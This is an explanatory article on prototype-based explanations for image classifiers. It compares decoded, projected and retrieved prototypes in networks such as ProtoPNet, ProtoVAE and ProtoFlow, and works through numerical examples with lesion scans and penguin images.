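# Learned and retrieved prototypes as explanations for image classifiers

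## What a prototype is and three ways to show one

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a species for a photograph of a bird, or "benign" or "malignant" for a scan of a lesion. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using pictures that people have already labelled. The trained network can be very accurate while giving its user no idea why it labelled a particular scan malignant.

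Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why a classifier made its decision. For images, they often use a heat map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the decision. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) report doubts about whether such maps reflect what happens inside the network. Their paper is about explanation by example, in which the user sees a second picture beside the first and is told, for instance, that this lesion is malignant because it resembles that one. The explanation is itself a data point, either a whole sample or a crop from one.

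Computer scientists have long known the idea as case-based reasoning, in which a system retrieves a similar past case, reuses its solution, revises it to fit and retains the result. Explanation methods mostly borrow the first step. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar practice in medicine, where a radiologist compares a suspected tumour with typical tumour images. Methods differ in where the comparison image comes from and whether the classifier used it to compute the label. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the classifier used.

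### Images as points in latent space

Judging how closely one image resembles another requires a measure of distance. Comparing pixels works poorly, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes many pixel values even though people would still see the same picture. A classifier addresses this with an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called a vector. Training pushes the encoder to give similar vectors to images of the same class. Each vector can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a latent space, where closer points represent more similar images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network for handwritten digits whose encoder compresses the 784 pixels of each image into 40 numbers, so each digit becomes a point in a 40-dimensional space.

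If f stands for the encoder, the usual distance between images x and y is the straight-line distance between their points:

d(x, y) = ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ = √( Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y))² )

Some systems instead compare the angle between the two vectors (cosine similarity). One reason to compare encoder outputs is accuracy, since nearest-neighbour methods tend to do badly on raw pixels, as Li and colleagues point out. Poché and colleagues give a reason that matters more for explanation: the distance between encoder outputs depends on the model being explained, while pixel distance depends only on the images.

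Training determines what the network treats as close, and people may judge similarity differently. In *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021) describe a bird patch that a person might take to be about the colour green. The network matched it to a patch of another colour. They tested the match and attributed it to texture, contrast and shape. Such a mismatch between closeness in latent space and visual similarity is a similarity gap.

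### Prototypes of whole images and of parts

A learned prototype is another point in latent space. The digit network has 15, which start at random positions. Training adjusts them together with the encoder, using a loss that penalises wrong labels and draws each prototype towards some encoded training image. The network labels a new image using its distances to the prototypes. In the simplest arrangement, which Li and colleagues mention as a special case, each class has one prototype and the image gets the class of the nearest one. Their network instead learns a weight for every pairing of prototype and class, so all the distances contribute to the label.

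The word "prototype" has several meanings. In few-shot learning, where a system has to learn a new class from a handful of images, a prototype may be the average of those images' vectors, and it doesn't have to look like a real picture. Li and colleagues want it to be very close or identical to a training image. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, defines it simply as a vector in latent space. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a vector extracted from a training image. These differences affect whether the picture a user sees is what the network compared.

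Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* that the term "prototype" is also used for both whole images and parts of images. A prototype in the digit network represents an entire "3", while a part prototype represents a patch, such as a beak or a calcified vessel in a breast X-ray. To find parts, the encoder has to preserve position, so it outputs a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet uses a 7 × 7 grid for a bird photograph. It compares each part prototype with every cell and keeps only the best match.

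Soria and colleagues illustrate this with example numbers for two species of penguin. Their image has a 2 × 2 grid, and they use five prototypes, named for the reader's convenience: emperor beak, emperor neck patch, black back with white belly, royal beak, and royal crests. The prototypes' best matches in the image have similarity scores of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, where higher means more alike. The weights towards "emperor penguin" are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0, so that class totals 10 + 30 + 7 = 47. The weights towards "royal penguin" are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15, so that class totals 5 + 80 + 30 = 115. The network therefore classifies the image as a royal penguin. If the display has room for only one prototype, the user sees the royal beak, which has the highest similarity score.

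### The whole model or one decision

Prototypes can provide both global and local explanations. All of a network's prototypes exist before any new image arrives, and looking through them shows what the model as a whole compares images with. This is a global explanation, a standard term in the field that *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses. Looking through them all can take a long time, since Chen and colleagues, for example, used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 patches in total. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, for example by stating that the royal beak scored 8 and so added 80 points.

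A retrieved case is a real training image that the system selects because it is nearest to the query, the image being examined. It is local, so a different query may retrieve a different image, and it doesn't have to represent many images as a prototype does. For example, the chest X-ray system in *CheXtriev* (2026) finds the stored radiographs with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.

*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to its end users, distinguishes between typical and similar examples, which roughly correspond to the textbook case and the lookalike. A typical example has the same predicted label as the query but may have different features. A similar example shares the query's features but may have a different label.

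### Getting a picture out of a vector

A learned prototype is a vector, so it has to be shown as an image before it can explain anything to a user. One way is to train a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into images. The synthetic image it produces from the prototype is called the decoded prototype. Poché and colleagues leave generated images out of their survey, partly because generating them means using one model to explain another.

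Another way, display-only projection, is to find the training image or patch whose vector is nearest to the prototype and show it, while still using the learned vector in the computation. Replacing projection, often called "push" in the literature, uses the same search but overwrites the learned vector with the nearest one, so the prototype becomes the encoding of a training image.

### Six scans on a plane

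To see the difference, suppose an encoder maps each lesion scan to two numbers, so the latent space is a plane, and the training set has six scans. The query maps to (3.6, 1.2).

| Scan | Label | Position | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | benign | (0, 0) | 3.79 |
| B2 | benign | (1.5, 1) | 2.11 |
| B3 | benign | (1.5, 2) | 2.25 |
| M1 | malignant | (4, 1) | 0.45 |
| M2 | malignant | (6.5, 2) | 3.01 |
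| M3 | malignant | (7.5, 3) | 4.30 |

We use the average of each class as its learned prototype, (1, 1) for benign and (6, 2) for malignant. Real training would seldom put the prototypes exactly there, but averages are easy to check. The classifier assigns the query to the class of the nearest prototype. The query is √(2.6² + 0.2²) = 2.61 from the benign prototype and √(2.4² + 0.8²) = 2.53 from the malignant one, so it is narrowly classified as malignant.

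Display-only projection does not change that answer. The real scan nearest to (6, 2) is M2, half a unit away, so the screen shows M2. But M2 is 3.01 from the query, and both B2 and B3 are closer to the query. The query fell slightly nearer to one point than to another, and neither point has a scan, but a doctor who reads the display literally would suppose that the query fell near M2.

Replacing projection moves the malignant prototype to M2 and the benign one to B2, each half a unit to the right of its class average. The query is now 3.01 from M2 and 2.11 from B2, so its classification changes to benign. The display is now exact, because B2 is itself the nearest prototype, but the classifier has changed. The boundary between benign and malignant moved with the prototypes, past both the query and M1, so M1, a training scan labeled malignant, is now classified as benign (2.50 from B2 against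 2.69 from M2). Real networks have some protection against this. Chen and colleagues train theirs so that real patches cluster around the prototypes before the replacement, and they retrain the last layer after it.

Retrieval finds the scans nearest to the query, without using prototypes. The nearest is M1, a malignant scan at a distance of 0.45, far closer than any other in the set. M1 appears to support the original classifier's answer, which was also malignant, but it contributed to that answer only as one of the three scans in the average. The retrieved scans could also decide the label by voting, as in a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, where k is the number of neighbours that vote. With k = 1 the answer is malignant, but with k = 3 it is benign, because B2 and B3 outvote M1.

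The example is contrived, with a query near the border and one malignant scan well away from the other two. For a query well inside either class, all these procedures would agree. But doctors presumably want an explanation most when a scan is borderline. We can't tell from the example whether the lesion is malignant.

### Learned vectors and real pictures

A prototype can therefore combine learned and real elements. Under display-only projection, the user sees a real patient's scan, but the model computes with a learned vector that isn't the encoding of any patient's scan. Under replacing projection, the vector starts out learned and is then replaced by the encoding of a real scan. A retrieved case is a real image, but its selection depends on a trained encoder, and a different encoder might not have retrieved M1. For any system, it helps to ask separately which vector is used in the distance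 calculation and where the displayed image comes from.

Published systems differ in when they replace prototypes with training vectors. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023) describes Proto-Caps, a network whose prototypes stand for attributes that radiologists scored. Prototype training begins after 100 epochs (passes through the training images), and the procedure then replaces each prototype with the most similar training vector every ten epochs. ProtoTree, the decision-tree design in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), replaces its prototypes after training ends.

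The gazelle classifier in *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026), which tells males from females in camera-trap pictures, keeps its learned vectors instead of replacing them. Each prototype is a set of these vectors, and a second pass through the training images finds the images that activate the set most strongly, for display. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), a prototype is a ball, a region around a point in latent space, and the user sees several training patches that fall inside it rather than a single patch.

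For medical imaging, Hou and colleagues divide learned prototypes into "explicit" and "implicit" ones. An explicit prototype is a vector taken from a particular training image, which in practice means replacing projection. An implicit prototype stays a learned vector, whether the user sees it through display-only projection or through a decoder. The scheme does not cover retrieved cases. Of the 17 medical models in their table, 14 use explicit prototypes and three use implicit ones, so in published medical work the image shown to the user usually corresponds to the vector used in the calculation.

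They add that implicit prototypes generally perform better, probably because training has more freedom in placing them. The evidence for this within medicine is thin, since it comes from only three models. The term "implicit" also covers both real scans from the training set and synthetic images generated by a decoder, which no user would confuse.

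## Prototypes learned in latent space and drawn by a decoder

Decoding is the most direct way to picture a learned prototype, because the decoder turns the same vector that the classifier compares with the input into an image, without using a real image as a substitute. However, the decoder is a second network, and its errors can distort the picture. Li and colleagues' digit network is the early example of this approach.

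### The digit network step by step

Li and colleagues joined an autoencoder to a small classifier and trained the two together. An autoencoder pairs an encoder f, which turns an image x into z = f(x), with a decoder g, which rebuilds the image from z. The classifier also works from z. Its prototype layer holds m learned vectors p₁, …, pₘ of the same length as z, and it computes the squared distance from z to each of them:

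dⱼ = ‖z − pⱼ‖²

A final linear layer multiplies these distances by learned weights and adds them up, which gives each class k a score:

vₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼ dⱼ

A standard function, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The last layer receives distances rather than similarities, so the weights that matter most are negative. The prototype that decodes to a 0 has a weight of −25.66 towards the class "0". A squared distance of 1 from that prototype therefore lowers an image's score for "0" by 25.66, while a squared distance of 0.1 lowers it by only 2.57. The predicted class is roughly the one whose score is lowered least. For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all decoded to 6s, and the network gave "6" a probability of 99.99%.

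A prototype's picture alone can mislead a user about which classes the prototype affects, so the user also needs its weights. One of the 15 prototypes decodes to a 2, but its weight towards "2" is −2.69, weaker than its weights towards "7" (−4.82) and "8" (−4.14). Li and colleagues attribute this to the digit's shape, which looks like a 7 with its tail hidden and like an 8 with two of its ends joined.

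A decoder can draw these prototypes because each one represents a whole image. As *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out, such a prototype has the same size as the encoder's full output, so the decoder can take it directly as input. A part prototype fills only one or a few cells of the encoder's output grid, so a whole-image decoder lacks values for the remaining cells.

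### The four terms of the loss

Training minimises the sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

The numbers λ, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. Li and colleagues used 0.05 for all three on the digits.

E is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classification errors. It grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. R penalises poor reconstruction. It is the average squared difference between each of the n training images and what comes out of the decoder:

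R = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖g(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

The other two terms concern the prototypes:

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

R₁ penalises the distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image, which pulls every prototype towards a real example. R₂ penalises the distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype, which pulls every image towards a prototype. Searching the whole training set for R₁ at every step would be slow, so Li and colleagues searched only the current random batch of 250 images.

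R₁ and R₂ look alike, but different prototype positions minimise them, as the six lesion scans show. With the prototypes at the class averages, (1, 1) and (6, 2), each lies half a unit from its nearest scan, so R₁ is 0.25. The squared distances from the six scans to their nearest prototypes add up to 12, so R₂ is 2.00. Moving the prototypes onto the real scans B2 and M2 reduces R₁ to zero but raises that sum to 12.5 and R₂ to 2.08. The rise would be larger if M1 were still nearest to the malignant prototype, but M1 is now closer to the prototype at B2. R₁ is smallest when each prototype sits on an actual case. If the encodings stay fixed, R₂ is the quantity that k-means clustering minimises, and it is smallest when each prototype sits at the average of its cluster. In the real network the encoder also changes during training, which can reduce the conflict by bringing the cases closer together.

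### Digits, cars and clothes

Li and colleagues tested the design on three sets of small images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network with 15 prototypes reached 99.22% accuracy on the test images. Replacing the prototype layer with an ordinary layer gave 99.24%, and removing the decoder as well gave 99.23%, so the prototypes barely reduced accuracy. The decoded digits were sharp. Three of them were 6s with differently shaped loops, and two were 3s with different curves.

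The second set contained computer-rendered cars seen from 11 angles, and the task was to name the angle. With 11 prototypes, the network scored 93.5% on the test images, against 94.2% for a version without the decoder and prototype layer, a difference of only one image out of 154. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the network design used for the digits scored 89.95%, within the range of 87.6% to 92.5% for ordinary networks of similar complexity.

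Li and colleagues also used the cars for an ablation, an experiment that removes one piece of a system to see what it contributed. When they removed R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars, with or without R₂. When they removed only R₂, the prototypes looked like cars, but some resembled each other and the set did not cover the range of angles. Li and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no score for realism. Still, the results without R₁ indicate that minimising the classification loss can produce prototypes that decode to nothing recognisable.

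### Why decoded pictures blur

The decoder learns from the reconstruction error R, which compares reconstructions of training images with the originals. A prototype has no original to compare with, so R doesn't measure the accuracy of its picture. Li and colleagues argue that the picture can be trusted because the decoder is continuous, so a prototype very close to an encoded training image should decode to a similar picture. They also checked the reconstructions, whose squared error, summed over 784 pixels, averaged 4.22. That is a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range per pixel, which is good enough for recognising a digit.

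The argument weakens as the prototype moves away from the training images. Suppose one scan has a bright spot on the left, another has the same spot on the right, and the prototype lies midway between their encodings. A continuous decoder must change one picture gradually into the other as the vector moves between them, and no term in the loss constrains the images in between. The decoder may well produce two faint spots at the midpoint. Squared error encourages this, because when a vector could represent any of several images, the output with the lowest expected error is their pixel-by-pixel average. That average is blurry if the images differ in fine detail, and can be anatomically impossible if they differ in anatomy.

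In *Diffusion Mental Averages*, Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026) generated 1,000 pictures of a concept such as "dog" or "astronaut", averaged their vectors in the latent space of an image autoencoder, and decoded the average. The decoded averages were blurry and scored −2.26 on ImageReward, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer, while the paper's own method scored 1.00. This is a hard case for averaging because that latent space keeps much of each image's spatial layout and the 1,000 pictures aren't aligned.

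A decoder must preserve finer detail in medical images than in images of digits. *MedVAE* (2025), a family of autoencoders for medical scans, adds a second stage of training because reading the scans depends on subtle features. Blurring that would only soften the edge of a handwritten 3 might erase the features a radiologist looks for.

### ProtoVAE and prototypes as averages

One remedy is to train the decoder on more of the latent space. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a small cloud of points, described by a mean and a spread, and passes a random point from the cloud to the decoder. This also trains the decoder on the area around each encoding. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) builds a prototype classifier on a VAE, partly because prototypes far from the training data tend to decode badly.

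ProtoVAE assigns each class a fixed number of prototypes, five or ten in the main tests. It turns distance into similarity with a formula from ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues' part-prototype network:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance and ε a small positive number, so s is large when the image lies on the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A linear layer turns the similarities into a label. The loss has a classification term and a reconstruction term, as before. A third term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, pulls each image's cloud towards the prototypes of its own class, and most strongly towards the most similar ones. A fourth keeps the prototypes of a class from all settling at the centre of the class. ProtoVAE has no counterpart to R₁, so nothing ties a prototype to a single training image.

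Gautam and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier using the same encoder, and with ProtoPNet adapted to that encoder. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2 | 94.7 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.5 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 83.9 | 67.8 | 84.6 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.7 | 58.7 | 87.5 |
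| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3 | 88.6 | 92.2 |

ProtoVAE loses no accuracy by using prototypes on these datasets. Its lead over ProtoPNet is less reliable, because ProtoPNet reaches 84.9% on CIFAR-10 in a later comparison, discussed below. That is 17 points higher than here and about level with ProtoVAE, so much of the gap probably comes from the experimental set-up.

Removing the KL term from the digit model cut its accuracy from 99.4% to 58.8% and spoiled the decoded pictures. But removing both the KL term and the term that spreads the prototypes apart left accuracy at 98.9%. The harm presumably came from spreading the prototypes apart without the KL term to move the encoded images with them.

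The decoded prototypes are still blurry, especially on CIFAR-10. Gautam and colleagues defend the blur as a sign that a prototype represents the true mean of part of a class, so that only the features its members share stay sharp. As evidence, they show each prototype beside its three nearest training images. The images nearest one dog prototype show white dogs on dark backgrounds, and those nearest one banana prototype show bananas that face left. In a further test, on telling men from women in photographs of celebrities, varied features such as the background came out blurred while hair and skin colour were clear.

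Averaging over prototypes' neighbours explains some of the blur, but a weak decoder also produces it. The model's reconstructions of real CIFAR-10 photographs were less crisp than those for the other datasets, and averaging can't be the cause there. Gautam and colleagues write that their global explanations can only be as good as the decoder. A user who sees a blurry patch in a decoded prototype can't tell whether the class varies there or the decoder failed. Reconstructions of known images give some idea of how much of the blur comes from the decoder.

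Using more prototypes and giving reconstruction more weight in the loss both made the pictures sharper. With three prototypes per class on CIFAR-10, the automobile prototypes were hard to recognize as cars, while 20 per class captured cars from several sides. When reconstruction had 100 times its usual weight, the sketched cats gained whiskers. Increasing this weight may reduce accuracy. A larger model for house numbers scored 92.2%, but 91.2% when reconstruction counted ten times as much.

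### An exact inverse

In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024), Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues object that any autoencoder's picture of a prototype is only approximate. Their model, ProtoFlow, replaces the autoencoder with a normalizing flow, a network in which every step can be reversed. The encoder f then has an exact inverse f⁻¹, which serves as the decoder, so no separate decoder has to be trained. Unlike the digit encoder, a normalizing flow can't compress an image, because its output must contain at least as many numbers as the image does.

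A flow also gives the probability density of an image, through the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p(f(x)) · |det(∂f/∂x)|

The last factor corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. ProtoFlow uses this formula to make each prototype a bell-shaped distribution in latent space, with its own mean and spread, instead of a single point. Each class is a weighted mixture of several prototypes. To label an image, the network computes how likely f(x) is under each class's mixture and divides by the total over all classes. To show a prototype, it can run the prototype's mean, or random points drawn from its distribution, backwards through the flow.

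ProtoFlow scored 99.36% on MNIST, 91.54% on CIFAR-10 and 69.80% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Carmichael and colleagues list other prototype networks at 84.6% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10, including the higher ProtoPNet figure. But ProtoFlow started from a flow already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of invertible prototypes. Accuracy was lower on finer distinctions, at 59.80% for 102 kinds of flower and 53.58% for pet breeds. The available pre-trained flows also limited images to 64 × 64 pixels, which is too coarse for most diagnostic scans.

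Carmichael and colleagues trained two versions of their model on CIFAR-10, with and without a loss term that rewards consistent answers when an image is slightly altered. With the term, the means of the prototype distributions decoded to fairly recognisable pictures, but ordinary random samples from the same distributions decoded to noise. The researchers had to sample from a narrower part of each distribution to get presentable images. Without the term, the decoded means were blurry and uninformative, while the samples looked like real members of the class. The training images lay closer to the means in this second version, which helps explain the better samples.

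So an exact inverse removes the decoder's error but doesn't guarantee that the picture is a good explanation. The image that corresponds to a latent point may be noise, or it may be clear while nearby points correspond to noise. The second problem is also relevant to Li and colleagues' network and ProtoVAE, because both show one decoded point per prototype and a user can't see what lies around it. Removing 78% of ProtoFlow's prototypes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 91.54% to 91.13%, so many of them were also unnecessary.

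### Diffusion models as decoders

Diffusion models are a common way to generate sharp images. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by text or a vector. If that vector is a prototype, the model acts as a decoder that rarely produces blurry images.

Much of the work on decoding prototypes from latent space comes from dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images. *Label-Consistent Dataset Distillation with Detector-Guided Refinement* (2025) clusters the latent vectors of each class and passes the cluster centres, with their labels, to a diffusion model. *Dataset Distillation Based on Saliency-Driven Prototype Alignment* (2026) uses heat maps from small classifiers to refine the vectors before clustering, so that the centres reflect the regions that distinguish a class. Both methods aim to produce good training data,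 and neither draws the prototypes that a classifier uses to make its decisions.

The 2025 method can generate many different pictures from one prototype, and it relies on this to replace a picture that turns out badly with another from the same centre. This is awkward for explanation, because the prototype fixes only part of what appears and the diffusion model fills in the rest from its own training. Poché and colleagues' worry about using one model to explain another applies most strongly here, since an invented detail looks as sharp as a real one. With a VAE, missing information at least tends to show up as blur.

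Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues reduce this arbitrariness. They start with 1,000 noise patterns for the same concept. At each early step, they average the activity in a middle layer of the network and adjust every pattern towards that average. The patterns converge, and almost all of them end as the same sharp picture. The average distance between repeated pictures of a concept was 0.031 on one standard measure, compared with 0.168 and 0.180 for two distillation methods. One concept took about ten hours on a single graphics card. The picture summarises what the generator has learned, so it does not explain a separate classifier. Like other averages, it can also hide variation. The single picture for "fan" showed only an electric fan, and the other kinds appeared only after clustering. A rare form of a disease could drop out of a class picture in the same way.

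In medicine, *IMPROVE* (2024) comes close to using diffusion to draw a classifier's prototypes. A classifier learns a prototype vector for each class, and these vectors then guide a diffusion model's image generation. The paper reports more clinically valid images than the original diffusion model produced. However, it aims to produce plausible synthetic images, and plausibility alone is not evidence of what the classifier compared. *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (2026) instead uses prototypes linked to real training scans to explain synthetic MRI images.

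Other medical work uses diffusion to explain a classification without a prototype. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) generates counterfactuals, which are altered images that would receive a different output. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses the diffusion model itself to classify chest X-rays and skin lesions, and maps where its reconstruction changes when the assumed diagnosis changes. These pictures start from the patient's own image and have a narrower scope than a class prototype.

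A method can also avoid decoding prototypes by generating the images first. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate an image of each class from a text description, and an existing encoder to turn that image into the class prototype. With one image per class, the user can see the exact image whose encoding the classifier compares with the input, as when projection replaces a prototype with the encoding of a training example, except that this image is synthetic. If several images are generated per class, the prototype is the average of their encodings and no single image matches it.

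### A class summary that belongs to no patient

A decoded prototype can omit details that a real image has to include. Li and colleagues' decoded cars all had the same average colour, because colour is irrelevant to the viewing angle. Their decoded clothes kept the outline but lost stripes and collars. House-number photographs often include neighbouring digits, yet ProtoVAE's prototypes showed only the digit that defined the class, while ProtoPNet's nearest training images included the neighbouring digits too. For a class of lesions, the equivalent would be a picture of the typical lesion without one patient's ribs, scanner settings or unrelated disease. None of the tests of Li and colleagues' network, ProtoVAE or ProtoFlow described here used medical images, so they don't show whether this would work.

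A decoded prototype is also not any one person's scan, which matters for privacy, but how far this holds depends on the loss. If R₁ pulls one of Li and colleagues' prototypes all the way onto a training image, the decoded prototype is a reconstruction of one person's image and summarises the class no better than that image would. ProtoVAE drops this pull, so its prototypes are closer to a true average but have more of the blur that R₁ was meant to prevent.

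## Learned prototypes tied to real training images

A network needs no decoder if each of its prototypes is the encoding of a real image, because that image can illustrate the prototype. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on this idea. They argue that Li and colleagues' decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs, and that removing it makes the network easier to train. Later designs differ mainly in how closely they tie each prototype vector to the image patch displayed for it.

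### Scoring a patch

ProtoPNet takes the convolutional layers of a standard image network, such as VGG or ResNet, and adds two small layers. For a bird photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of the 7 × 7 output grid holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and each prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the distance d from a prototype to all 49 cells and turns each distance into a similarity score:

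s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

ProtoVAE later borrowed this formula. The small number ε prevents division by zero and sets the highest possible score. With ε at 0.0001, chosen here for illustration, an exact match scores 9.21, a patch at distance 0.1 scores log(1.01 / 0.0101) = 4.61, and a patch at distance 2 scores log(5 / 4.0001) = 0.22. The score drops steeply near the prototype and levels off farther away. Moving from distance 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the score by 1.35, while moving from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 0.12. A class total therefore depends mostly on the few prototypes that match closely.

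The 49 scores form a coarse heat map, and the network keeps the highest one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. With the same ε, those scores correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 0.55. The last layer then weights and adds all 2,000 scores, as in the penguin example.

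The picture of a prototype also comes from a heat map. Chen and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the source photograph, then crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the map's values.

### The cluster and separation costs

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. Every prototype belongs to one class, with a weight of 1 towards that class and −0.5 towards every other class. The loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy:

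Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min over own-class pⱼ, min over patches z of image i, of ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min over other-class pⱼ, min over patches z of image i, of ‖z − pⱼ‖²

The cluster cost, Clst, is small when every training image has at least one patch near a prototype of its own class. The separation cost, Sep, has a minus sign, so it falls as the patches move away from the prototypes of other classes. If a sparrow photograph's closest patch to any sparrow prototype is 0.2 away, and its closest patch to any other species' prototype is 1.5 away, the photograph adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the cluster sum and −(1.5²) = −2.25 to the separation sum.

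The fixed weight of −0.5 has a similar effect. If a patch in the sparrow photograph scores 4 against a warbler prototype, the warbler total rises by 4 and the sparrow total falls by 2. A warbler prototype that represented something common to many photographs, such as a branch, would cause such errors throughout the training set.

The cluster cost resembles R₂ in Li and colleagues' loss, which pulled every image towards a prototype. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to R₁, which pulled every prototype towards an image. If one sparrow prototype matches a patch in every sparrow photograph, the cluster cost for that species is small, wherever the other nine prototypes lie. The classification loss also pulls on those nine, because closer matches raise the sparrow total, but no term requires each of them to be near a real patch.

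### Replacing the prototypes and refitting the last layer

The second stage is projection, which replaces each prototype with the closest patch from the training images of its own class. This takes about as much computing as running the training images through an ordinary layer of the network. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) calls the step crucial to ProtoPNet's claim to be interpretable, since it equates each prototype with a patch that people can look at. The paper's attacks on the network concern a separate problem, the similarity gap.

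The third stage refits the last layer with the encoder and the prototypes frozen. Its loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the weights between prototypes and classes they do not belong to, which pushes those weights from their initial value of −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues add the penalty to avoid explanations of the form "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a warbler". Refitting only the last layer is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The refit also improves accuracy, and the three stages can run more than once.

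ProtoPNet's accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the encoder. It beat an ordinary classifier with the same encoder by up to 2.9 points with the two VGG encoders and trailed it by up to 3.5 points with the other four. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but left users with three sets of prototypes to look through.

### When replacement leaves a prediction unchanged

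Overwriting a prototype changes the classifier, so Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when the change is harmless. It concerns an image that the network classified correctly before the replacement. Let b be a prototype before replacement, a the same prototype afterwards, and z the image's nearest patch to b. The theorem requires some number δ between 0 and 1 for which all of the following hold:

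- For every prototype, z is still the image's nearest patch after the replacement.
- Every prototype of a wrong class moves only a little: ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every prototype of the correct class moves only a little, ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1+δ) − 1)‖z − b‖, and was close to the image to begin with, ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1−δ).
- All classes have the same number of prototypes, m′, and each prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own class and 0 towards the rest.

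The correct class then loses at most Δ = m′ log((1+δ)(2−δ)) points, and no wrong class gains more than Δ. If the two highest class totals were at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

These conditions are demanding. With δ = 0.5, a wrong-class prototype may move by at most 18% of its distance to the nearest patch in the image, and a correct-class prototype by at most 22%. Each correct-class prototype must also lie within 0.71 of some patch in the image, so a bird with one wing hidden may fail this condition. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is 10 log 2.25 = 8.11, and the correct class needs a lead of 16.2 points. Other values of δ lower the required lead only slightly, and never below 20 log 2 = 13.9 points, even if the prototypes barely move.

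A lead of 13.9 is about 1.4 points per prototype. That seems achievable for a clear photograph, since the sparrow's head alone gave a lead of 2.5 in the earlier comparison. But the theorem doesn't cover borderline images. In the example of the six scans, each prototype moved by only about a fifth of its distance to the query, and the answer still changed because the query was almost equally far from both.

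The assumption about weights is also an idealisation, because the weights towards other classes are still −0.5 at the first replacement and are refitted only later. Chen and colleagues take the theorem to mean that confident, correct predictions do not change if the prototypes move only a short way, and they rely on the cluster cost to keep the moves short. But that cost can be small even when some prototypes are far from any patch, so a developer would do better to measure accuracy before and after replacement than to rely on the theorem.

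### Keeping the learned vector

Display-only projection avoids the problem, and the last layer needs no repair, but the picture no longer matches the vector exactly. If the nearest training patch lies 0.3 from the prototype, for example, ProtoPNet's formula gives that patch a similarity score of only 2.49 out of a possible 9.21, and a new image could match the prototype much better than the patch does. Users can't tell unless the display also gives the distance.

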